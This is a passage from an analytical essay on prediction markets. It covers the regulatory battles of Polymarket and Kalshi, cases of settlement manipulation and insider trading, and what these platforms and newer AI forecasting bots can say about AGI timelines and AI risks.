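The greatest practical difference from Intrade is how fast traders can deposit money. Cryptocurrency can reach Polymarket within minutes, so traders are no longer kept out by slow transfers, as Trader B's opponents were on Intrade. But a manipulator can deposit money just as fast, and Polymarket had no limit on bet size when its French trader backed Trump in 2024.

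Intrade's customers had to take its word that their deposits were safe. On Polymarket's international exchange, a program on a public blockchain holds the stakes, and anyone can check the balance. An executive can't transfer the money to a private account, though customers could still lose it if the code is faulty or the company that issues the dollar-pegged currency fails. Kalshi's customers rely on a clearing house that must keep their money separate from the company's own. Kalshi sometimes takes part in trades on its own exchange, as the legal scholar Steve Vladeck noted in *262. Sports Bets, Swaps, and the Kalshi Mess* (2026), which gives it a conflict of interest that Intrade's design avoided.

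Secure custody doesn't stop people from depositing stolen money. In February 2026 a payment processor was rejecting more than 80% of Polymarket's American deposits as fraudulent, according to *WSJ* (Tupikova, 2026), an iGaming Times summary of a Wall Street Journal investigation. Polymarket's head of compliance wrote up the problem and then resigned.

### The legal routes after Intrade

Metaculus and Manifold don't take cash bets, so they avoid the law that ended Intrade's American business. Predictious, which opened in 2013, the year Intrade closed, took bets in bitcoin. Its customers didn't need a bank or a card, but they still had to trust the operator with their coins. Using bitcoin also didn't resolve the CFTC's objection to Intrade, which was about the contracts, not the currency.

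The CFTC raised that objection against Polymarket in January 2022, fining it $1.4 million for running an unregistered exchange, and Polymarket agreed to shut out Americans. In November 2024 the FBI searched the home of its founder, Shayne Coplan, reportedly because the Justice Department suspected that Americans were still betting there. The CFTC and the Justice Department dropped their investigations in July 2025, after the Trump administration had taken a friendlier line. Polymarket then paid $112 million for a small exchange that already had a CFTC licence, and reopened to Americans that December.

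Kalshi got its licence first, in November 2020, then fought the CFTC over what it could list. In September 2023 the CFTC barred its contracts on which party would control Congress, saying they amounted to gaming and were against the public interest. Kalshi sued. A year later a federal judge ruled that the agency had exceeded its authority, because an election is not a game, and in October 2024 an appeals court let trading go ahead. The CFTC dropped its appeal in 2025. Americans could now bet legally and on a large scale on elections, the subject Intrade had been best known for.

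Kalshi is now in dispute with state gaming regulators, who say that its contracts on sports matches are unlicensed betting. According to Arnold & Porter's *Prediction Markets at a Crossroads* (2026), the cases depend on two questions about the Commodity Exchange Act, the federal law that the CFTC enforces. The first is whether the contracts are "swaps", a type of derivative that the act defines to include payments that depend on an event with potential economic consequences. The second is whether the CFTC's exclusive authority over swaps displaces state gambling law.

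Federal appeals courts disagree about whether federal law displaces state law for Kalshi's sports contracts. In April 2026 the Third Circuit ruled two to one that it probably displaces New Jersey's, as Finance Magnates reported in *Federal Courts Now Disagree on Kalshi's Sports Contracts*. On 28 August the Ninth Circuit ruled for Nevada, holding that Kalshi was unlikely to show that its sports contracts were swaps, according to Proskauer's *Hedge or Bet* (2026). The Sixth Circuit ruled against Kalshi in September, in cases from Ohio and Tennessee. On 17 November the Fourth Circuit ruled two to one for Maryland. Raymond (2026), in *Kalshi loses bid to prevent Maryland from policing prediction market*, reports that the two judges in the majority had different reasons, while the dissenting judge thought the contracts were plainly swaps.

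The Supreme Court will probably have to decide. Three petitions were pending there in early November, and *39 States, the Cabazon Band and the NFL Ask the Supreme Court* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that 39 states and the District of Columbia want it to take New Jersey's case. Some states have gone beyond civil suits. Minnesota passed a law banning prediction markets from August 2026, which the Justice Department challenged in court. In October, Utah charged Kalshi and its two founders with felonies, a day after the CFTC sued to stop the state from enforcing its gambling laws against the company.

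The CFTC, which sued Intrade, now goes to court on behalf of the exchanges it licenses. It has proposed rules to put its "exclusive jurisdiction" in writing, as Law360 reported in *CFTC Proposes Rules To Codify Prediction Market Authority*. In November it approved separate data-reporting rules for some contracts in which both sides deposit their worst-case loss, as Intrade's traders did, according to Crowdfund Insider's *CFTC Publishes Final Rule Concerning Data Reporting Requirements For Certain Event Contracts* (2026). On 4 December it approved changes to Regulation 40.11, which it had used against Kalshi's election contracts, as Newsroom America reported in *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities* (2026).

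In July 2026, a year after dropping its earlier inquiry, the CFTC had reportedly opened a new one into Polymarket, according to PYMNTS's *CFTC Investigation of Polymarket Broadens Compliance Questions for Prediction Markets* (2026). In November it warned Kalshi to expect charges. A licensed exchange can list a contract by certifying to the CFTC that the contract follows the rules. *The US Government Just Issued a Stark Warning to Kalshi* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Kalshi allegedly offered dozens of products without notifying the agency. Kalshi called this a procedural error over "a handful of contracts", many of which were not yet trading.

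None of the four appeals court cases is about elections or economic statistics, and a contract on inflation presumably fits the definition of a swap better than one on a football match. But most of the trading is on sport, so a defeat in the Supreme Court could take away much of the income that keeps the other markets open.

### Deciding what happened

Any written question can still lead to a dispute like the one over North Korea's missiles at TradeSports, but the newer platforms have changed who settles it. On Manifold, the question's author usually decides, and may have bet on the question.

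For most of its history, Polymarket's international exchange has used a system called UMA to settle questions. Someone proposes an answer and puts down a deposit, which they lose if the answer is wrong. If nobody objects within a set period, the answer stands. If someone objects and the dispute continues, holders of UMA's digital tokens vote, with one vote per token. This takes the decision away from the exchange, but token holders can vote on questions they have bet on. In March 2025 they voted that Ukraine had agreed to a minerals deal with the United States, although the two governments had not yet concluded one. One holder reportedly cast about a quarter of the votes. Polymarket acknowledged that its users had not expected the result, but it gave no refunds.

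Bettors can also try to influence the source a ruling depends on. In November 2025 a map from the Institute for the Study of War, a research group in Washington, briefly showed a Russian advance into the Ukrainian city of Myrnohrad, though there was no evidence of one. The advance disappeared from the map after a Polymarket bet on the city's capture closed. In March 2026 people with large bets on an Iranian missile strike allegedly threatened an Israeli journalist, Emanuel Fabian, to make him change his report of it. Fabian went to the police, and Polymarket banned the users involved.

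The best-documented case of settlement manipulation, studied by Dai, Jia and Yu (2026) in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, involves a Polymarket contract that paid $1 if Bitcoin was higher at the end of a five-minute window than at the start. A trader could buy the contract and then buy Bitcoin just before the close. If that purchase pushed Bitcoin above its starting level, the winnings on the contract could exceed the trader's loss when the price fell back. Hanson and Oprea's argument that manipulators attract better-informed traders does not resolve this problem, because the manipulator changes the outcome as well as the forecast.

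After the contract's launch on 12 February 2026, net order flow on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, rose by about 50% in the last ten seconds of each window. In the 6% of windows that were almost even just before the close, the jump was 3.9 times as large as in the others. About a quarter of the price movement in these windows reversed within ten seconds, whereas news would have had a more lasting effect. The tenth of windows with the most unusual late trading numbered about 1,600. When the late orders in these windows went against a side that the market had given a chance of 90% or more, that side lost 34% of the time, compared with 1% in normal windows.

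That comparison overstates the case a little, since unusually large orders move prices and cause upsets whatever the motive. The paper also classifies 821 of some 243,000 accounts as manipulators because they made money in the suspicious windows. These accounts made $8.2 million in those windows and broke even elsewhere, while ordinary traders lost $7.6 million. Choosing accounts by their winnings guarantees that they look successful, so the $8.2 million is not independent evidence of manipulation.

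Better evidence came in August 2026, a few weeks after Bloomberg reported the study's first version, when Polymarket began settling the contract on the average price over the last 60 seconds instead of the price at a single instant. A push in the final ten seconds now moved the settlement price only a sixth as far. The surge of late orders largely disappeared, and the remaining late orders no longer changed who won. Polymarket's fifteen-minute contract had shown only a 7% rise in late orders and no detectable effect on the price, even under the old rule. A longer contract or an averaged price therefore seems to solve the problem for Bitcoin, but averaging can't be applied to a question that depends on one map or one reporter.

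### What people bet on

Kalshi and Polymarket together handled almost $5 billion in bets in September 2025 and about $24 billion in April 2026. In October 2026 Polymarket's American exchange alone handled about $14.8 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Polymarket Reports a $1.8 Billion Revenue Pace as U.S. Trading Climbs* (2026).

Most of this money is on sport. In October 2024, just before the presidential election, politics made up 69% of Polymarket's volume and sport 25%. By July 2026, sport had risen to 82% and politics had fallen below 6%. Asterisk estimates that sport makes up roughly 90% of Kalshi's volume.

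The *Asterisk* essay examines how much of the rest is useful to anyone except the bettors. Its author started with about 194,000 markets on the two exchanges, nearly all from January 2024 to March 2026, excluded whole categories such as sport, and used AI tools to sort the remainder. That left 6,797 markets that might help someone monitor a risk, interpret the news, plan for a policy, check a leader's claims or learn something new. These attracted about $466 million a month in early 2026, around 2% of the two exchanges' total that April. That was down from $534 million around the 2024 election, and the median market had shrunk from $81,000 to $42,000.

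Much of this money is on a few subjects. Of the $1.25 billion bet on markets that help people interpret the news, 85% was on American interest rates, which futures markets and professional economists already forecast. Markets on less popular subjects did badly. Kalshi's early markets on COVID-19 attracted an average of $8,000 each, and one gave a 3% chance that German cases would pass a level they soon passed because of Omicron.

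The author also tested whether markets with more money are more accurate by comparing prices 7, 30 and 90 days before settlement with the outcomes. Higher volume was associated with higher accuracy in markets that lasted at least 90 days, about a quarter of the sample, but there was no statistically significant relationship in shorter markets. The author suggests that popular topics may attract badly informed bettors first and experts later, or that a large volume may come from a few people betting thousands of dollars each, as on Intrade in 2012. Volumes weren't assigned at random, so the link in long markets doesn't prove that money made them more accurate. Informed people and large bets may go to the same questions.

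Accuracy in the potentially useful markets stopped improving in early 2025, even though total betting kept growing. The essay's author chose which markets counted as useful and runs a company that sells AI forecasts, a rival product. Another analyst might classify the markets differently. The essay could not compare the accuracy of the real-money exchanges with that of Manifold or Metaculus because they had too few questions in common. Metaculus, where the author used to work, had by then published thousands of well-calibrated forecasts over more than ten years, with very little effect on what institutions did.

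## What these platforms can say about AI timelines and risks

The best-known forecasts of AI progress concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do any intellectual work a person can. Question writers have to define AGI by a test that a judge can check, and their choice of test can change the forecast date by years.

### The questions and the current answers

The most cited question is Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* preserves its criteria. A single system must pass a two-hour Turing test, exchanging text, images and audio with judges who are trying to expose it as a machine. It must score at least 90% on average on a broad set of exam questions, with no subject below 75%, and solve at least 90% of a set of programming problems on the first attempt. Given suitable robotic hardware, it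 must also assemble a detailed model car from written instructions, so a system that could do every office job but not build the car would not count.

In February 2025 Metaculus's median forecast for the arrival of general AI was April 2030. By 24 December it had moved to May 2033, according to Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?*, and in February 2026 it was April 2033. The latest median, from between July and October 2026, is 8 November 2030. The quartiles are March 2028 and October 2036, so after six years of forecasting the middle half of the probability still covers more than eight years. An easier question about "weakly general" AI has a median of September 2027. The Decoder reported an earlier median of January 2026, but the question was still open after that month passed.

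Manifold has a series of markets on whether AGI will arrive before each coming year. *Will we get AGI before 2026?* defines AGI as a system that can "theoretically perform any intellectual task that a human being can". In early 2025 the prices were 14% for AGI before 2026, 47% before 2028 and 57% before 2029. The probability therefore reached 50% during 2028, about two years earlier than on Metaculus, perhaps because Metaculus also required the system to assemble a model car. The user who created the series later deleted their account, so the person who was supposed to apply its very subjective criterion was gone. Manifold traders then had to consider whether to replace the criterion with a Turing test.

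Polymarket and Kalshi let people bet on a question that was easier to judge, whether OpenAI would announce in 2025 that it had created AGI. Early that year, the prices for Yes were 27% and 24%. OpenAI made no such announcement, so Yes lost. An announcement is a poor stand-in for AGI, because OpenAI could have made one for publicity and another company could have created AGI first. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to choose its words carefully. Its agreement with Microsoft reportedly ended Microsoft's access to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI reached AGI, which the two companies had defined by profits of $100 billion.

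Defining AGI carefully can lead to a very different forecast date. In *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, Lee (2026) contrasts two forecasts. The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report* predicts AGI in 2027 without defining it. A Forecasting Research Institute panel gives a median of 2050 for AI that outperforms top-decile experts at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a human. The forecasters also differ, so the definition may not explain the whole gap.

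The platforms have fewer questions about risk, and fewer people answer them. On Metaculus, 168 forecasters collectively give a 1% chance that humans will be extinct five years after AGI. Only 28 have forecast the share of Americans who will be working at that point, and their median is about 40%. Manifold has questions for 2026 about a binding AI treaty between at least three countries and an agreement among the leading companies to stop advancing capabilities for at least a month.

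### What ten years does to a price

Intrade's election contracts usually settled within a year or two. Suppose instead that a trader thinks an event has a 2% chance of happening within ten years and can earn 4% a year elsewhere. If the price of Yes is p, betting against the event costs 1 − p and pays 1 with a probability of 98%. The same money invested elsewhere would grow by a factor of 1.04¹⁰, or about 1.48. Holding the bet to the end is better only if

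0.98 > 1.48 × (1 − p),

which requires a price above about 34%. At 20% the contract costs ten times what the trader thinks it is worth, and the trader still does better to leave it alone. Buying Yes makes sense only below 1.4%. A trader who thinks the chance is 50% has no reason to trade at any price between 34% and 66%.

Lionel Page and Robert Clemen made a similar argument in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?* (2013) and tested it on a large set of past trades, apparently from Intrade. Prices were reasonably well calibrated near the deadline, but further from it they were too low for likely events and too high for unlikely ones.

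Exchanges can solve this by paying interest on stakes. If the exchange also pays 4%, betting against the event becomes worthwhile at prices above 2%, rather than above 34%. In 2025 Polymarket followed Kalshi in paying interest, though only on selected long-running markets. The trader still has to believe that the exchange will last ten years, about as long as Intrade did.

Paying interest to traders doesn't help with a contract on human extinction, because nobody would be left to collect. A Yes contract is worthless to its buyer, so its price should be close to zero even if every trader expects extinction. Metaculus has the same problem with points. Forecasters can be scored only if humanity survives, and in that case a very low probability of extinction scores well. The 1% forecast may be sincere, but the incentives would have produced a low number anyway.

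Someone who expects extinction could instead accept money now and promise to repay more later. That is a real bet, but it means lending to a person who doesn't expect to be around to repay, and an exchange that freezes enough money to cover each side's worst-case loss can't offer it. Manifold has another workaround, a contract that settles at whatever probability of doom its author holds at the end of 2026. The author put it at 25% in late December 2025. This contract can pay the people who are right, but it rewards them for predicting the author's opinion rather than whether doom occurs.

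### Whether and when

The price of a contract with a deadline depends on both whether traders expect the event to happen and when. *Whether Is Not When* (Fan, Sun and Zhao, 2026) separates the two using Polymarket, which often lists the same question with several deadlines. A week before the United States struck Iran on 28 February 2026, the contract for a strike by that date traded at 20%, the one for 31 March at 63%, and the one for 31 December at 75%. Traders thought a strike was likely that year, but gave it only a 27% chance (20/75) of happening by 28 February if it happened by 31 December.

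A study of 338 such sets of contracts on geopolitical events found that prices added 0.25 bits of information per day about whether an event would happen, compared with the base rate for similar questions. They added only 0.04 bits about when it would happen, compared with assuming that each day was equally likely, so timing made up about an eighth of the total. When prices gave an event less than a 20% chance, the dates they implied were less accurate than treating each day as equally likely.

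We can read Manifold's AGI series the same way. The early 2025 prices implied that if AGI came before 2029, there was a 25% chance (14/57) that it would come before 2026. Metaculus asks forecasters for a distribution of dates, so readers don't have to reconstruct one from separate prices, but this format doesn't give forecasters better information about timing.

Fan and colleagues studied only geopolitics, and their estimate of the timing information is so uncertain that the true figure could be zero. The comparison may also be unfair to AI forecasters, because a government can keep the date of an attack secret until the last hour, whereas many measures of AI ability follow visible upward trends. But forecasters can use a trend in test scores to predict the date of AGI only if they agree on which score counts as AGI.

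### Asking easier questions

In Overcoming Bias' *Hewitt on Futarchy*, Hanson replied to Paul Hewitt, a critic who doubted that any market could forecast national welfare twenty years ahead. Hanson wrote that accuracy falls as forecasts extend further ahead, but never to zero, and that a market only has to do better than the institutions that make such guesses now. He acknowledged that the direct comparisons so far had covered fairly short periods.

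Prediction markets should be judged against other sources of forecasts, and for AI those sources may be weak. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked forecasts against 18 months of progress. The public and superforecasters (people with the best records on geopolitical questions) underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better, and company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. Todd had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility, so the result favors his earlier view, though his own numbers had also been too low. Most of these forecasts involved no bets, so forecasting without bets avoids tying up money but doesn't guarantee good answers. Hanson's reply also addresses noise more than bias. In a market that pays no interest, an unlikely event can stay priced at 20% even when every trader knows that is too high.

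One remedy is to ask about the near future. In December 2025 the best score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, was 18.8%. Manifold ran a market on whether a system would reach 80% during 2026, and later in the year the price was about 99%. Questions like this settle quickly and have clear answers, but it is hard to work out what they imply about AGI. Epoch AI, a research group, compared forecasts of AI progress in 2025 from people who expected human-level AI by 2030 with those from people who expected it later. The two groups did about equally well. They disagree partly about how much benchmark gains change the world, which a year of scores can't settle. Todd's longer comparison does suggest that people who expected slow progress have lost some credibility.

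Conditional questions, like the paired markets in Hanson's futarchy, seem better suited to policy, but Scott Alexander's *Mantic Monday*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains how their prices can mislead. In its example, economic growth would be 3 points higher under Democratic policies than Republican ones, whatever else happens. There is also a 25% chance of an oil discovery, which would raise growth under either party and make a Republican victory much more likely. The conditional prices then differ by only 1.4 points, because a Republican victory is partly a sign of oil. Similarly, if governments would sign an AI treaty only after a frightening accident, disaster could look more likely with a treaty than without one, even if the treaty helps.

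Alexander suggests a second set of markets on what the conditional prices will be the day before the election. By then people will know about the oil, and in his example the expected prices differ by the correct 3 points. This is clever, but it needs four markets, and it's hard to find enough traders for even one on most AI questions. Metaculus has already tried conditional questions, and according to the Asterisk essay, hardly anyone used the answers.

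The essay's figures are discouraging for all of these remedies. It counted dozens of AI markets on Polymarket and Kalshi, with about $25 million in volume, less than 0.4% of the volume in the markets it considered potentially useful. Most were bets on which company would have the best model on a certain date. Kalshi's weekly version used Arena, a ranking based on users' votes, which a company could top with a more likeable model. In January 2026, Astral Codex Ten found no markets on larger questions, such as whether AI would be misaligned.

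These markets could help someone who has to choose an AI supplier. The Deep View's *Prediction markets* notes that traders favoured Google's Gemini well before Gemini 3 came out and alarmed OpenAI. But settling a bet on who will be ahead in June doesn't require knowing how far ahead the leader is or how close it is to AGI.

### Betting on the next release

The people who know most about unreleased models work for the companies that build them. OpenAI fired an employee who had "used confidential OpenAI information in connection with external prediction markets", according to an internal message quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. The company did not name the employee or describe the trades. The data firm Unusual Whales flagged 77 suspicious positions on OpenAI events since 2023. In one cluster, 13 new accounts bet $309,486 before OpenAI launched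 its browser, according to Particle News' *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Use of Confidential Data on Prediction Markets*.

In May 2026 federal prosecutors charged Michele Spagnuolo, a Google engineer, in connection with $1.2 million in Polymarket winnings. They alleged that he had used unpublished data on Google's most searched people of 2025 (Fortune, 2026). BeInCrypto had earlier reported that the same account won more than $150,000 by picking the exact release date of Gemini 3.0 Flash. In September his lawyers asked the court to dismiss the charges (Slashdot, *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling*, 2026).

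Economists praised the Saddam Hussein contract because its price moved before the news. Astral Codex Ten makes the same argument today, that insider trading is bad for the other traders but "should only increase accuracy". Some evidence suggests that insiders' information reaches prices. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Prediction market traders mimic potential military insiders, threatening operational security* reports that more than half of large bets on military long shots won, although each cost at most 35 cents on the dollar. Professional traders appeared to copy the likely insiders, which would spread the information further. In *Kalshi CEO says prediction markets can catch insider trading* (Stephanie, 2026), Kalshi's chief executive, Tarek Mansour, says that open trading records make insiders easier to catch.

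*The Absolute Insider Mess of Prediction Markets* objects that ordinary traders and market makers will leave if they keep losing to insiders. In Kyle's model, their departure would reduce how much informed traders can earn. Insiders who got their information for free would keep trading, but outsiders who have to pay for research might stop. Markets on questions about the next decade depend on those outsiders, since no one at OpenAI or Google knows when AGI will arrive.

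Early information can also reach a market too late to be useful. Fan and colleagues cite reports that six new accounts made about $1.2 million on the Iran strike by betting in the hours before it. A day before the strike, the contract for that date was at 7%. A release date that leaks the night before is even less useful to the public. Staff could give a market valuable information about what unreleased models can do, but OpenAI's policy forbids them to profit from it. A company that sets its own release dates can also decide which bets on them win.

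### When the forecasters are machines

AI systems have recently become about as good at short-term forecasting as the best people. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters from Metaculus with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, far too little to rule out chance. Their lead had been 1.25 points in spring 2026 and 20 points in spring 2025. Four of the professionals still beat every individual bot, and a team of all 274 bots lost by 12 points.

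AI systems overtook humans during the year in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and bots. Humans took the top two places in the spring. In July, Metaculus forecasters gave a bot a 15% chance of winning the summer contest, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported that on 20 August a bot was leading and AI systems held five of the top ten places. AI systems finished first and second, AFP reported in October.

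Bots could give thin markets the informed traders they lack. Astral Codex Ten describes an AI forecast that consulted 212 sources in five minutes and cost $8. That is cheaper than a human expert, but four times what it cost to move the largest of the Manifold markets in Rasooly and Rozzi's experiment. The founder of one forecasting company told Alexander that its AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. The founder didn't expect to repeat this, because the AI had already taken the easy money. Taking that money would also have corrected many prices. But bots won't correct prices in a ten-year market that pays no interest, because their owners, like human traders, can earn 4% elsewhere.

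AI systems could also make prediction markets unnecessary. Someone who asks an AI directly needs no opposing trader, deposit or exchange that will last a decade, and can ask about extinction. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) already publishes forecasts and reasoning from three AI systems alongside forecasts from experts and Metaculus. Astral Codex Ten suggests that markets may turn out to have mattered mainly as training data, a testing ground and prize money for such systems. That conclusion may be premature. On the questions that the benchmark ForecastBench takes from markets, forecasters are shown the current price, and none of 527 had demonstrably beaten it. An AI that relies on these prices would lose that information if the markets closed.

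The good results also come from questions that resolve within months. Alexander asked two AI systems how likely the United States and China were to agree to slow AI down, with cryptographic checks on data centres, and they answered 1% and 2.2%. He supports such a treaty and decided not to give up on it. He reasoned that the question was unlike those the systems had forecast well, and that AI experts had beaten superforecasters on AI before. He admitted that it was "a bad look" to reject the forecasts the first time they conflicted with his worldview.
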